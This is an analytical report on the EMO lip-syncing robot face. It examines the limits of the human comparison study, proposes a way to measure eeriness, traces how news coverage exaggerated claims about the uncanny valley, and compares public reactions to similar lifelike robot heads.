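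Careless answers might explain the difference between the men's and women's choices. If 44% of the women had clicked at random and the rest had chosen in the same proportions as the men, the women's choices would have been 54.8% for EMO's method, 25.8% for the loudness baseline and 19.5% for the landmark baseline, almost exactly the recorded results. But the same numbers could arise if the women paid as much attention as the men and found the three videos harder to tell apart, or if the two groups happened to judge different clips. The team's public archive, as Hu and colleagues describe it, contains robot images and synthetic videos but not the individual choices that other researchers would need to investigate further.

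The shortage of older people in the sample is a more serious gap. The supplement describes the group as balanced, but 1,279 of the 1,300 workers were 45 or younger. Nineteen were between 46 and 60, and two were over 60. The study can't show how older people judge the robot, although its makers propose elder care as one of its uses.

### Where people and the machine disagreed

EMO's method ranked first of the three in both people's choices and latent error, but the two measures ranked the baselines in opposite orders. The landmark baseline had a much lower latent error than the loudness baseline, yet people chose the loudness baseline 301 times and the landmark baseline 187 times. The loudness baseline led on 12 of the 13 clips and tied on the other.

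Workers named only their first choice, so this ranking does not show which baseline the 812 who picked EMO's method thought was worse. The minority who preferred a baseline may have had different tastes or paid less attention.

If the ranking is real, the most likely explanation is that latent error doesn't measure movement. It compares one frame at a time, while viewers see the frames in sequence. The landmark baseline chooses each pose separately, so the lips can jump between frames even when each pose is close to the target. A jaw that follows the volume of the voice is crude, but its movement fits the sound.

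Lee and colleagues found that people care a great deal about whether lips open wider for louder speech. They showed viewers two versions of a computer-animated head. In one, the lips were perfectly timed but did not open wider for louder speech. In the other, they opened wider but were 100 milliseconds out of time. Viewers chose the second version 82.6% of the time. Nobody has run the same experiment on EMO, but a similar preference could have helped the loudness baseline.

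The results in *ROSE* complicate this explanation. On that robot, people rated the landmark baseline above the loudness baseline for lip sync (2.05 to 1.69), which matches the machine score. They also rated the loudness baseline above random movements (1.38), which contradicts it. The order of the weaker methods may depend on the robot, the clips or the question, and small differences in latent error do not reliably predict what people will prefer. EMO's method beat all the simpler methods in both studies, so its advantage over them is the best-supported finding.

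### What the workers did not judge

The team did not ask anyone whether the robot was eerie, likeable or human-like, and did not show the workers a human face for comparison. A worker who found EMO deeply unpleasant would still have chosen its method if the lips matched the reference best, and that choice would have counted the same as any other.

Hu and colleagues write that they wanted to find out whether their method improved on simpler ones, as "a step in the right direction", more than to prove that the lips had reached some benchmark of realism. The results are good evidence that it did improve on them, but they do not support Hu's bolder statement that the team is close to crossing the uncanny valley.

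The supplement says the aim was modest partly because there was no established measure of lip movement, and adds that no past research on robot lips had reported human studies. The second claim is wrong, because Ishi, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of a formant-based speech-driven lip motion generation*, had people judge the lip movements of Geminoid F, a female android. They found that the movements looked more natural when the robot could also stretch the corners of its lips. The Columbia paper cites related work by the same four researchers.

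Researchers can also ask ordinary viewers to compare a talking robot with a human, as *Morpheus* (2025) did with another robot face. In that study, 50 people compared 20 clips of the robot speaking with recordings of humans and rated the robot's naturalness and emotional clarity. The average rating was 7.6 out of 10. The study did not measure eeriness either.

### How to measure eeriness directly

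A direct test would start with a questionnaire. Ho and MacDorman, in *Measuring the Uncanny Valley Effect*, developed one that measures human likeness, attractiveness and eeriness separately. According to *Uncanny Valley Effect* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database's catalogue of questionnaires about robots, it has 18 pairs of words, and people mark a position between the two words on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. Five pairs measure human likeness, including "synthetic" to "real" and "mechanical movement" to "biological movement". Four measure attractiveness, such as "ugly" to "beautiful", and nine measure eeriness, including "plain" to "weird" and "bland" to "uncanny".

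The separation matters because a single question about realism would miss any rise in eeriness that came with more human-looking lips.

The HRI Scale Database gives the questionnaire 69% against a checklist of good practice, and criticises its ambiguous definition of the uncanny valley effect and its lack of a proper test of validity. Some of the eeriness pairs, such as "predictable" to "thrilling", run from dull to exciting, so a robot that sings might get a high eeriness score for being entertaining. Adding plain questions about whether the robot is likeable or threatening would help, because a meta-analysis by Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2021) found that these were among the ratings that produced the largest uncanny valley effects. It also found that avoidance and viewing time were among the most sensitive indirect measures, so the experimenters could let people stop each video at any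 point and record how long they watched.

Five groups of viewers would each see one kind of speaker:

- EMO with its learned lip movements
- EMO with the loudness baseline
- a plainly mechanical talking head
- a more realistic robot, with skin of a natural colour
- a human being

All five speakers would say the same words in the same voice, filmed from the front in the same light. Each viewer would rate one speaker before seeing any other, because a robot may look stranger right after a person. Viewers would not see a reference clip, since people don't have one when they meet a robot. The experimenters would also need several human speakers, because a single unusually charming or awkward person could distort the comparison.

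A study of uncanny reactions would also need a more neutral script, such as directions to a railway station. In Columbia's test sentences, the robot discusses its own lack of consciousness and compares its value to a human's. This hardly matters when people are matching lip movements, but it could easily make a talking head seem sinister.

Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of the lip movements, because everything else about EMO would stay the same. If the learned movements made EMO seem more human, the eeriness ratings would show whether they were moving it out of the uncanny valley or further in. The other three groups would show whether these faces produced a valley at all, and how EMO compared with a person.

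The size of such a study is manageable. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and the smallest difference worth detecting is 0.3 points (both numbers are guesses), an experiment would need about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between two groups. Five groups would come to 1,250 people, slightly fewer than Columbia recruited. Failing to find a difference would not show that EMO is no eerier than a human, so to conclude that, the experimenters would have to decide in advance how small a gap counts as equal and then show that the true gap is smaller.

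Further versions could test the rest of the face. In *Automated Synthesis of Facial Mechanisms for Conversational Animatronic Robots*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate several versions of a robot conversation, including one in which only the mouth moved and one in which the neck stayed still. The full version scored highest, and they concluded that lip sync alone could not explain realism. *Reality Check* (2026) describes experiments with virtual characters that varied both movement and type of face and measured appeal and eeriness. EMO suits this approach because its eyes and neck could be still in one version and moving in another, and because its skin attaches with magnets, so the team could swap the blue face for one of a more natural colour.

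The sample should include a few hundred people over 60. Some of them should also meet the robot in person, since a video leaves out the motor noise and the experience of the head turning to look at them.

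## What news reports said about the robot

Nobody has published eeriness ratings for EMO, so press coverage is the fullest record of how people outside the laboratory reacted to it. At least two dozen outlets covered the robot in 2026. Few writers said how it made them feel, and those who did disagreed. Most of the others repeated what the university had told them, so the coverage contains much less independent evidence than the number of articles suggests.

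### What the reporters worked from

Reporters took most of their facts and quotations, and much of their angle, from Columbia Engineering's announcement. In its second paragraph, the university wrote that robots often look "lifeless, even creepy" because their lips don't move, then added, "But that is about to change." So "creepy" was part of the story from the start, whatever reporters themselves thought of the robot.

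Some outlets only passed on the announcement. The International Society for Presence Research (ISPR) reprinted it in full on its news blog on 3 February, as *Columbia U. engineers build a robot that learns to lip sync* (2026). SciTechDaily's *This Robot Learned to Talk by Watching Humans on YouTube* (2026) carries the byline of Columbia's engineering school and paraphrases the announcement almost paragraph by paragraph. A "funny walking gait", for example, became an "awkward step". Trend Hunter disclosed that it had used AI to help write *Columbia University’s EMO Robot Perfects Vision-Guided Lip Sync* (2026), which lists Columbia and New Atlas as its references.

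The story that EMO learned to lip-sync by watching YouTube is in the announcement but not in the paper, so other writers who told it had probably relied on the announcement, or on someone else who had. It is in the headlines of The Independent's *A robot learned to lip sync after watching hours of YouTube videos*, VICE's *This creepy robot learned to talk like a human by watching YouTube*, Jacobs's *This humanoid robot learned realistic lip movements by watching YouTube*, for TechSpot, and de Boer's *EMO Robot Learns Lip Movements by Watching YouTube Videos*, for Gadget Review.

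The same story appears with technical details from the paper or its abstract in two other accounts, Bild's *The Robot That Learned to Talk by Staring in the Mirror* for Hackster and *Researchers teach a robotic face to mimic human speech* by the staff of Tech Edition. Live Science also combines the story with technical details. It took the YouTube story from the announcement and added percentages from the human comparison, which the announcement leaves out.

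Nautilus' *The Quest for the Perfect Lip-Synching Robot* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, drew mainly on the paper. Like ScienceBlog, Nautilus described the AI-generated target videos but did not mention YouTube. Unlike most outlets, Reuters, The Debrief and Science News Explores obtained their own quotations from Lipson.

The table below lists sixteen of the articles. Where the publication date is uncertain, it gives the earliest or latest likely date. "Announcement" means Columbia Engineering's text of 14 January.

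| Outlet | Published in 2026 | Headline | Claim about the uncanny valley | Writer's own reaction | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nautilus | 14 January | The Quest for the Perfect Lip-Synching Robot | Quotes the paper's "one step closer" | None, but calls such robots "far from lifelike" | Paper |
| The Independent | Week of 14 January | A robot learned to lip sync after watching hours of YouTube videos | Eeriness "could be about to change" | None | Announcement |
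| Ticong, eWeek | 19 January | Columbia's EMO Robot Learns Realistic Lip Sync | Subheading "Crossing the 'uncanny valley'" | Movement feels "deliberate, not mechanical" | Announcement |
| SciTechDaily | 20 January | This Robot Learned to Talk by Watching Humans on YouTube | The barrier "may finally be weakening" | None | Announcement, reworded |
| Reuters | 22 January | Columbia engineers teach robot to lip-sync by watching itself and humans | The aim is to seem less "uncanny" | None | Announcement, interview |
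| VICE | January | This creepy robot learned to talk like a human by watching YouTube | None | "Freaky" face | Announcement, probably Live Science |
| BGR | By 24 March | A Humanoid Robot Learned Expressions From YouTube, And The Results Are Terrifying | The method "avoided" it | Video is "unnerving" | Announcement, probably Live Science |
| Live Science | 14 January or later | Creepy humanoid robot face learned to move its lips more accurately… | EMO "avoids" it | "Creepy", in the headline only | Announcement, paper |
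| The Debrief | 14 January or later | "This is the Missing Link in Robotics"… | Lipson: "on the path to crossing" it | "Lifeless, or even unsettling", perhaps adapted from the announcement | Announcement, email interview |
| Science News Explores | 14 January or later | Would lip-synching make androids seem less creepy? | Lip sync may overcome it | No creepy feeling at the singing | Interviews |
| ScienceBlog | 14 January or later | Mirror Training… | It "might finally have a bridge across it" | None | Paper, announcement |
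| New Atlas | 14 January or later | Lip-syncing robot watches your face to speak like you | None | None | Announcement |
| Jacobs, TechSpot | 14 January or later | This humanoid robot learned realistic lip movements by watching YouTube | Quotes Hu's "close to crossing" | None | Announcement |
| Bild, Hackster | 14 January or later | The Robot That Learned to Talk by Staring in the Mirror | Crossing it "may start with getting the lips right" | None about EMO | Announcement, abstract |
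| de Boer, Gadget Review | 14 January or later | EMO Robot Learns Lip Movements by Watching YouTube Videos | Agrees with Hu's "close to crossing" | Results feel "almost supernatural" | Announcement |
| Tech Edition | 14 January or later | Researchers teach a robotic face to mimic human speech… | Reducing the effect was a goal | None | Announcement, paper |

### How "one step closer" became "avoids"

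Columbia's announcement was the first to strengthen the paper's claim about the uncanny valley, from "one step closer" to Hu's "close to crossing." It acknowledged that the lip motion was far from perfect but left out the paper's broader admission that the robots were still far from natural. Of the sixteen articles in the table, only the one in Nautilus quotes that admission.

The announcement also changed the meaning of "uncanny valley." Columbia Engineering wrote that people forgive an awkward walk but not a faulty facial movement, and that this "high bar" is known as the uncanny valley. For Mori, the valley was a drop in affinity, not a standard of accuracy. If it were a standard of accuracy, any improvement in lip movement would be progress out of the valley, and a robot with accurate lips would have left it. Ticong adopted the new meaning, reporting that Lipson had described this unforgiving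 standard as the uncanny valley.

Live Science reported that EMO's mouth moves like a human's and inferred that the robot avoids the uncanny valley. The same article quotes Lipson's remark about "B" and "W", which conflicts with that premise. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premise, because a face with perfect lips can still have unsettling eyes or skin.

Live Science then presented the human comparison as a test of whether EMO was convincing. The reporter wrote that EMO "needed to be put to the test in front of real people" because many roboticists had failed to build a convincing humanoid. The article describes the task correctly, but a reader could easily mistake the 62.46% who chose EMO's method for the share who found the robot convincing.

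BGR wrote that the method "avoided" the uncanny valley, right after a sentence that begins "The researchers say". A reader would probably take this for one of the study's findings, but the claim is in neither the paper nor the announcement. BGR most likely took it from Live Science. Both articles use the verb "avoid", and both define the effect in terms of a robot's "actions" being close to natural or human ones but slightly off. It is unclear which article appeared first, so Live Science may have borrowed from BGR instead.

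Other writers made claims of intermediate strength:

- The Independent weakened Columbia's "is about to change" to "could be about to change". The same sentence, however, looks ahead to robots "indistinguishable from humans", which goes beyond anything in the announcement.
- ScienceBlog ended with the idea that the valley might finally have a bridge across it, and left open whether people should cross.
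- Bild had two versions. Under the headline, the robot had learned to speak "without creeping people out", but by the last sentence, getting the lips right was only a possible start.
- de Boer quoted Hu and added that watching EMO "suggests he's right". This is the only endorsement of Hu's claim that rests on watching the robot. Gadget Review states that AI helps to shape its content, so it is hard to know how far the line records a person's impression.

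Reuters and Tech Edition were more careful and said the researchers were aiming for a less uncanny robot. New Atlas did not mention the uncanny valley. CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, referred to it only by quoting Lipson's phrase "forever remain uncanny" in *Meet the robot that talks likes us*.

Nautilus published the most modest version of the claim on the first day, and Reuters was still cautious eight days later, so the claim did not simply grow stronger with time. Live Science made the strongest claim even though it had access to the paper and used its figures.

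### How much people look at lips

Lipson's argument for concentrating on the lips depends on a figure for how much people focus on a speaker's mouth, and that figure grew in a similar way. Nautilus reported that people look at a speaker's mouth up to half the time in loud places. The announcement and the paper's abstract, as reproduced by the Creative Machines Lab, put it at almost half of people's attention during any face-to-face conversation, noisy or not. BGR rounded this up to half, and TechEBlog's *Columbia University Emo Lip-Syncing Robot* gave it as "over half".

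Live Science gave a much lower estimate, citing a 2021 eye-tracking study in which people looked at their partner's face 87% of the time and spent roughly 10 to 15% of that time on the mouth. That works out to about 9 to 13% of the conversation, roughly a quarter of Columbia's figure.

Lipson told The Debrief by email that lip motion is half of the uncanny valley problem because people spend half their time in conversation looking at lips. His argument is much weaker if the true share in a quiet room is closer to a tenth. Lips may still matter more than their share of viewing time, since people could notice a bad lip movement in a brief glance, but that is a different argument from Lipson's.

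### Copied text and shared mistakes

Shared mistakes help show which articles are independent of one another. Hod Lipson is the James and Sally Scapa Professor of Innovation. The Independent attributed one of his quotations to "the engineers Hod Lipson, James and Sally Scapa", and The Debrief said the same three people led the team. Neither Scapa is among the paper's fifteen authors. Both outlets must have taken the names from Lipson's title in the announcement without checking who had done the research.

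Live Science wrongly reported that each of the robot's 26 motors can move in up to ten degrees of freedom. Ten is the total for the whole mouth. ScienceBlog gave the correct breakdown of the mouth's ten motors. Nautilus wrongly attributed the ten degrees of freedom to the magnetic connectors, which only attach the skin to the machinery.

VICE described the motors as "each capable of complex movement", which reads like a vaguer version of Live Science's mistake. Both articles cite eye-tracking research on how much people look at faces, then add that mouth movements affect what people hear, though neither point is in the announcement. Both also suggest that the landmark baseline copied the faces of other people, but it picked from stored images of EMO.

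CORDIS seems to have based its account partly on other news articles. It describes EMO "experimenting with its 26 facial muscles" in front of a mirror, the same words The Debrief used. The announcement correctly calls them motors. In the next sentence of the CORDIS account, the robot observes "how human mouths move during speech and song", a phrase that also appears in SciTechDaily's reworded announcement.

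Ticong put the university's narration about forgiving a funny walk in quotation marks and attributed it to Lipson. ISPR's editor did the same with the university's remark about faces being "the ultimate interface", attributing it to Hu. The Debrief's quotations from a Lipson "statement" are similar to those in the announcement but worded differently, so they may be paraphrases.

Jacobs made a more serious change by combining Hu's line about being close to crossing the uncanny valley with Lipson's prediction about robot faces and attributing both to Hu. Jacobs also shortened Lipson's words to "There is no future where humanoid robots don't have faces that move properly," which removed Lipson's warning that robots could remain uncanny and left only a prediction of success. ScienceBlog changed the same remark differently, reporting that faceless robots will forever remain uncanny, although Lipson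 was talking about robots with faces.

News reports also tended to increase the numbers. The announcement mentions a prediction of over a billion humanoid robots within ten years, but Jacobs and de Boer both wrote "billions". ECOticias' *They had a robot watch hundreds of hours of YouTube videos* (10 March 2026) changed the hours of YouTube to "hundreds of hours" in its headline, although its opening paragraph says only "hours".

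Most of these errors are harmless by themselves, but they show that reporters copied Hu's "close to crossing" from a single university publication, so a dozen reports of it amount to one researcher's opinion.

### The writers who reacted to EMO

Five writers gave some sense of their own reactions to EMO. BGR's reporter found the video unnerving, and VICE's reporter called EMO a "freaky floating robot face". The Canadian broadcaster Alan Cross responded with "Oh, dear" and compared EMO to Fiona, a lifelike robot in the television comedy *Silicon Valley* (Cross, in *The robots are coming for us*). But de Boer was impressed, and the reporter for Science News Explores didn't find EMO creepy while watching it sing.

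That last reaction is the most informative of the five, because the reporter can evidently experience the uncanny valley and EMO's singing did not trigger it. Sophia and Ameca had unsettled the reporter, while Pepper, a robot with a simple, childlike face, had been charming, as Mori's curve predicts. The reporter did see some jerkiness in EMO's head and eyes. TechEBlog called EMO's facial movements "smooth and not jerky", but gave the speed and quietness of the motors as the reason, so this may be a deduction from the announcement more than an observation.

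The writers who found EMO unsettling had different reasons. BGR's reporter called the video unnerving and praised its "perfect lip movements" in the same sentence. VICE's reporter began by complaining that robots' mouths always give them away, but ended by worrying that faces are becoming a less reliable guide to whom to trust. Cross's post opens with electronic devices spying on their owners. In Mori's account, a nearly human thing is eerie because something about it is wrong, but these writers seem at least as troubled by what EMO gets right, or by what robots might do with such skills. Better lip sync might remove the unease Mori described, but it would probably make these other worries worse.

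Similarly, OKDiario's *They programmed a robot to watch YouTube for hours* (2026) calls the story "a bit dizzying" in its headline, but this refers to the robot learning something nobody had programmed into it.

VICE reported that the results "unsettled even the researchers", but its only evidence was Lipson's remark about "B" and "W". Nothing in the announcement suggests that EMO unsettled the researchers, and Lipson said he can't help smiling back when a robot smiles at him.

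The Debrief wrote that the team's robots "still appear lifeless, or even unsettling". This closely follows the wording of Columbia Engineering's announcement, which used "lifeless, even creepy" to describe other robots, whose lips don't move. The Debrief's writer may have applied the description to EMO by mistake, or may have agreed with it after watching the videos.

Five people are far too few to estimate how the public feels. Even if they were a random sample of viewers, with three uneasy and two not, the 95% confidence interval for the share of uneasy viewers would run from about 15% to 95%. They aren't a random sample, because they write about technology or music for a living, and a writer who felt nothing in particular had little reason to mention it. Still, if both reporters were sincere, EMO unsettled the one from BGR but not the one from Science News Explores, so it unsettles some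 people but not everyone.

### Comments from readers

No one seems to have published a count or analysis of viewers' comments on Columbia's videos of EMO. The closest substitute is four comments under the New Atlas article, none of which calls the robot creepy.

One reader joked that no professor ever had a more fitting name than Lipson. Another wanted EMO to have a wider vocal range, from whispering to yelling, and a tongue, flaring nostrils and bulging eyes. A third saw weariness and fading hope in the robot's expression and added, "I feel this in my soul." The comment was probably a joke, but it is closer to sympathy than revulsion.

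The longest comment proposed a law requiring humanlike robots to have a distinctive colour or marking, because the reader worried that machines would become impossible to tell apart from people. EMO's blue tint already works somewhat like such a marking. The reader's examples included robots that open credit accounts, commit assault and apply for marriage licences.

These comments are anecdotes from readers of a technology site who had just read an article that mentions neither creepiness nor the uncanny valley. Even thousands of comments under a video would have similar problems, because people with strong feelings are more likely to post and early comments can set the tone for later ones.

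### What the headlines can show

Headlines are weaker evidence than the articles beneath them, partly because the reporter may not have chosen the words. For example, the page data for two articles about other robots list a "Headline Approver" who was not the author. The articles are *Live Hong Kong Concert Highlights How Creepy Humanoid Robots Really Are* (Baterna, 2026, SlashGear) and *Humanoid robots are getting even creepier (this one can cry on command)* (Vătu, 2026, Engadget). The page data also list a separate "Pitcher" for each article and the source of the idea, which was "Other Media" for Vătu's article.

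These details don't show who wrote the headlines about EMO, but they are a reason not to assume that "creepy" in a headline was the reporter's own reaction. This is especially true at Live Science, where the reporter never calls EMO "creepy" in the text. The closest phrase there, "eerily realistic", describes a Chinese company's robot head.

Editors also often present robot faces this way. An earlier example is TechRadar's *Expression-matching robot will haunt your dreams*, about Emo (2024). Its reporter found the robot eerie and placed it in the uncanny valley. Because the press uses the same language for so many different robots, that language is weak evidence about any one of them.

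Counting how often the word "creepy" appears would also be misleading, because it isn't always a complaint about EMO. Live Science and VICE used it in their headlines to describe the robot. But Science News Explores asked in its headline whether lip sync would make androids less creepy, and a ScienceDaily headline on the Creative Machines Lab's web page is "The breakthrough that makes robot faces feel less creepy".

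Only three of the sixteen headlines in the table, those from Live Science, VICE and BGR, call EMO or its results creepy or terrifying. These three may not be independent judgements, since VICE and BGR both seem to have borrowed from Live Science. Most of the other headlines describe what the robot learned to do. CNET's headline, which is also on the lab's page, was "This Lip-Syncing Robot Face Could Help Future Bots Talk Like Us".

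The press list on that web page is also incomplete. Its twelve entries include Columbia's own announcement and the Nautilus article twice, but none of the three articles with hostile headlines. The lab may have left them out deliberately, or it may have made the list before they appeared. Either way, the list makes the coverage look friendlier than it was, while a search for "creepy robot" would make it look more hostile.

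Headlines may also influence the reactions they appear to report. Someone who reads "creepy" before watching a video is already looking for something creepy. An experiment could measure this effect by showing the same short clip of EMO to three groups, one with Live Science's headline, one with New Atlas's and one with no headline, and asking each group to rate how eerie the clip is. If the first group's ratings were clearly higher than the others', the headline would account for part of the unease people report after reading such articles.

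## Public reactions to similar lifelike robot heads

News reports on comparable robots from 2024 to 2026 show no clear sign that reactions became milder as robot faces improved, which would be expected if better facial movement makes robots less unsettling. Writers and viewers still called new faces creepy, and they complained more about eyes, skin and expressions than about lips. However, the reports are too patchy to rule out a shift toward milder reactions, and the two robots most closely related to EMO were not speaking when people judged them.

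### Emo (2024)

The closest comparison is the Columbia lab's earlier robot face, which also had 26 motors and blue silicone skin. Hu and six co-authors presented it in *Human-robot facial coexpression* (2024) as a robot that could smile at the same time as a person instead of a moment later. According to Science News' *This robot can tell when you're about to smile*, slow reactions can make a robot seem awkward and eerie, and well-timed smiles might relieve some of that feeling.

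TechRadar's reporter wrote that Emo's expressions changed as rapidly as the researcher's but thought "eerie" was too weak a word for them. The reporter found the smile unlike a normal human smile, the sad face cringeworthy and the surprised one "haunting", and also blamed the head shape, eyes and skin, which looked human but not human enough. In Mori's essay, slowing a smile to half speed spoiled it, but Emo's expressions looked wrong to this reporter even though their timing was good.

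Other reporters were less harsh. In Popular Science's *A robot named ‘Emo’ can out-smile you by 840 milliseconds*, the writer doubted that everyone would be smiling by the end of the video and joked that the silicone skin was meant to make the machinery a little less creepy. The Science News writer compared Emo to the Blue Man Group, who perform in blue make-up, and showed no sign of unease.

Emo had no voice in 2024, so bad lip sync can't explain any of these reactions. Hu told Science News at the time that people quickly lose interest in robots that talk by moving only their jaws. The 2026 version addressed that problem, but better lips would not satisfy anyone who, like TechRadar's reporter, disliked the eyes, skin and head shape.

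### AheadForm

Hu also founded AheadForm, which makes lifelike robot heads, in 2024, according to Live Science's *Chinese tech company develops creepy ultra-lifelike robot face*, which describes the company's Origin M1 head. In the 2026 lip-sync paper, Hu and colleagues list AheadForm, Inc., New York, as Hu's present address and declare no competing interests.

AheadForm gives its robots realistic skin, while the Columbia lab uses blue skin. In *Chinese humanoid robots reach sci-fi levels of realism*, a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Chen presents AheadForm's choice as a way to avoid the uncanny valley. In Mori's terms, the company is trying to reach the far side of the valley.

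*一款靠脸吃饭的机器人，让雷军连投两轮* (周, 2026), a Chinese trade article about AheadForm's investors, reports that the company built a robot version of a video-game character with skin heated to 36.5°C, close to human body temperature. The prosthetic hand Mori described was eerie partly because it felt cold, so warm skin might make the robot less eerie to people who touch it, but it makes no difference to people watching a video.

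周 also explains why realistic skin is hard to animate. The motors can't properly pull skin that is too stiff, so the expression looks wooden, while skin that is too soft can deform, tear or sag. A small error in a motor's force or position can turn a smile into a twitch at the corner of the mouth. These problems affect any silicone face but are probably more noticeable on one that could otherwise pass for human.

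The M1 also seems to appear, unnamed, in press coverage of EMO. In its article on EMO, Live Science wrote that Hu's team "is not the only one" trying to make humanoid robots more lifelike. Its first example was an "eerily realistic" head in a video that a Chinese company released in October 2025.

This was almost certainly the M1, which Live Science had covered in October. That article uses nearly the same words to describe AheadForm's aim of making interactions between people and robots feel more natural, and it names Hu as the company's founder. Only the date doesn't match, because AheadForm had posted its video on 17 September. Live Science was right that AheadForm and the Columbia lab are separate organisations, but a reader would not have learned that Hu was behind both faces. The two heads are also technically related, since 周 traces AheadForm's technology back to Emo (2024).

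### Reactions to the Origin M1

AheadForm introduced the M1 in a one-minute YouTube video. The head blinks, nods and looks around. It has cameras in its pupils, and up to 25 motors move its face. EMO has at least as many motors, so extra motors do not explain the M1's more human appearance.

Within a week, Thompson (2025) called the head "awe-inspiring and unnerving in equal measure" in *Humanoid robot head made in China leaves people shocked*. Live Science used "creepy" in its headline but described the head in the article as a convincing imitation of a human face. It later used "creepy" for EMO too.

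Notebookcheck's *This robot head looks so realistic, it's creepy*, published on 7 October 2025, gives the best account of what viewers disliked. Many people who commented on the video of the M1 robot head admired the engineering, and some called the M1 the most realistic robot face so far. Others found it creepy or disturbing, particularly because of its unnatural blinking and fixed gaze. One viewer jokingly compared it to the Terminator.

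The complaints about blinking and staring fit Mori's idea well, because they concern small faults in a face that otherwise looks human. Viewers also frequently described one moment, when a lens flashes in the robot's eye, as "disturbingly real". This reaction is harder to explain, because the flash comes from a camera and should have made the robot look more mechanical. Perhaps viewers mistook it for the glint of a living eye. The robot's exposed wiring and mechanical sounds, which Notebookcheck's reporter also noticed, do not seem to have bothered people as much.

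None of these descriptions mentions the M1 speaking, and the company was still developing lip sync for its heads in July 2026. The M1 apparently made people uneasy without speaking. A robot face can therefore seem creepy without poor lip sync, although poor lip sync could still make a talking face creepier.

### The Origin F1 and the reactions in 2026

AheadForm's Origin F1 followed in March 2026. It is probably the subject of Future Timeline's *New robot head pushes into the uncanny valley* (2026), which describes an "ultra-realistic" head from a Chinese startup. As with EMO, the reaction was mixed. The article's headline put the robot in the uncanny valley, but its opening sentence raised the possibility that the valley might soon disappear.

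People packed around the F1 to look at its face at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, according to the introduction to *对话首形科技U航* (2026), an interview with Hu by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai). The writer felt that anyone sitting opposite the F1 while it waited for them to speak would forget that it was made of motors and code. This is the warmest reaction to any of AheadForm's heads, but it introduces a friendly interview with the company's founder. The crowd is also weak evidence that people liked the robot, since people gather around things that disturb them too.

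In the interview, Hu said that investors and people in the industry did not think the project could be done when Hu described it to them in 2024, and that they began to change their minds only after some of the videos became popular in 2025. Hu recalled feeling worried and a little afraid when the first video became popular, and agreed with the interviewer that the experience had been both a delight and a fright. Hu seems to have been referring to the sudden attention rather than the robot's face.

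According to the introduction, a video of the F1 opening its eyes for the first time has been viewed more than 100 million times on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. 周 describes what seems to be the same video but calls the robot Emo, describes it as having the delicate skin and appearance of a young girl, and says the video had become popular more than a year earlier. If 周 is right, the video is older than the F1, and viewers were reacting to a different head.

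The comments that 周 quotes from this video are enthusiastic. One viewer wanted to know the company's stock code, and another wanted to be Plankton, the villain in *SpongeBob SquarePants* who is married to a computer. The comments on the two videos are weak evidence that Chinese viewers like these faces and Western viewers find them creepy, because the M1 in the YouTube video looks like a man and the robot in this one looks like a girl. 周 and Notebookcheck also chose which comments to report, and neither counted them.

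The video has more than a million likes, which 周 takes as proof that people will watch these robots, but not that enough customers will keep buying them. Likes are also weak evidence about eeriness, since someone can enjoy a video because the robot in it is frightening.

Spooky (2026) wrote about the M1 again on 30 July, in *This $150,000 Eerily Realistic Humanoid Robot Head Is Making People Uncomfortable*. Spooky, who writes for the website Oddity Central, first claimed that the head was making "a lot of people" uncomfortable, but later said only that it was creeping "some people" out. Neither phrase is based on a survey or count, and both could be true even if discomfort were very rare. If 100 million people watched a video and one in a thousand found it disturbing, 100,000 viewers would be uncomfortable.

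The article's date is also misleading, because Spooky described the M1 as a recent creation although AheadForm had shown it ten months earlier. The article may reflect reactions from 2025, so it is poor evidence that people still felt the same way in summer 2026.

### Sophia's concert in Hong Kong

Like EMO, Sophia, a humanoid robot made by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics, sings. It performed three original songs with the Hong Kong Baptist University (HKBU) Symphony Orchestra on 29 April 2026. HKBU (2026) wrote in its announcement that the songs' orchestral parts prompted listeners to think about reality, existence and embodiment.

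Writers disagreed about Sophia as sharply as they did about EMO. Baterna cited the June concert as an example of how creepy humanoid robots are, pointing to Sophia's transparent skull and "eerie facial expressions". Baterna also recalled that Sophia had once said it would destroy humans. That remark could easily affect how someone feels while watching Sophia sing, even though it has nothing to do with how the robot moves.

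Ho's *Sophia the robot learns to sing*, in the *South China Morning Post*, described the same concert warmly. It said Sophia closed its eyes as the music swelled and chatted to the audience between songs like a promising young diva. The newspaper had some connection to the event, since the conductor, Johnny Poon, first came across Sophia in one of the paper's videos. Baterna's article relied on the university's press release and photographs. Neither writer was well placed to report how the audience reacted.

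Sophia's songs were also very different from EMO's. One urged listeners not to be afraid, and another, "Human Grace", was meant to comfort a friend who was feeling low. EMO's pleading lyrics could make its singing seem creepier than Sophia's, however well its lips move.

### Writers who reacted to more than one robot

Most of these reports come from different people describing different robots, so a milder reaction could mean that the writer was more tolerant. Two reporters each wrote about more than one robot, which partly avoids this problem.

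Sophia unsettled the Science News Explores reporter, but EMO did not. This is the best sign in the press that newer faces may be easier to watch. EMO's lips may not explain the difference, though, because EMO also differs from Sophia in having blue skin and no exposed skull.

Lance Ulanoff, who wrote TechRadar's article on Emo (2024), wrote about a new lifelike robot from the Chinese company UBTech two years later. The summary of that article, *UBTech just introduced its first full-size Ultra-Bionic humanoid robot* (Ulanoff, 2026), calls the robot "an imperfect combo of cool and creepy". This is kinder than the verdict on Emo, but UBTech's robot has a full body and comes from a different manufacturer, and an editor may have written the summary instead of Ulanoff.

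Moya, a recent robot made by the Shanghai startup DroidUp, was also called creepy despite its finer facial movements. It can raise an eyebrow slightly or twitch the corner of its mouth, as people do without thinking. SlashGear called it "as creepy as it sounds" in the headline of *'Biomimetic AI Robot' Debuts In China*. Moya's designers wanted it to look much more human than EMO, which may have made its faults easier to see even if its movements were better.

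Ulanoff objected most strongly to the purpose of UBTech's robot. The company wants to make replicas of loved ones, an idea dismissed in the headline as "a hard no". AheadForm has a similar product line that, according to 周, copies a real person's appearance and voice. Better lip sync would make such copies more convincing, but it would not satisfy people who object to making them at all.

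## Explanations of the uncanny valley and experiments on talking faces

Press reports can't show whether better lips would have made these robots less unsettling. That depends partly on why nearly human faces unsettle people, which psychologists still dispute. Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, tested predictions from nine theories. Four explanations are most relevant to EMO: the face breaks a pattern the brain expects, its features don't match one another, viewers can't tell whether it is a person or a machine, or it seems to have a mind. These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when only a robot's lips improve.

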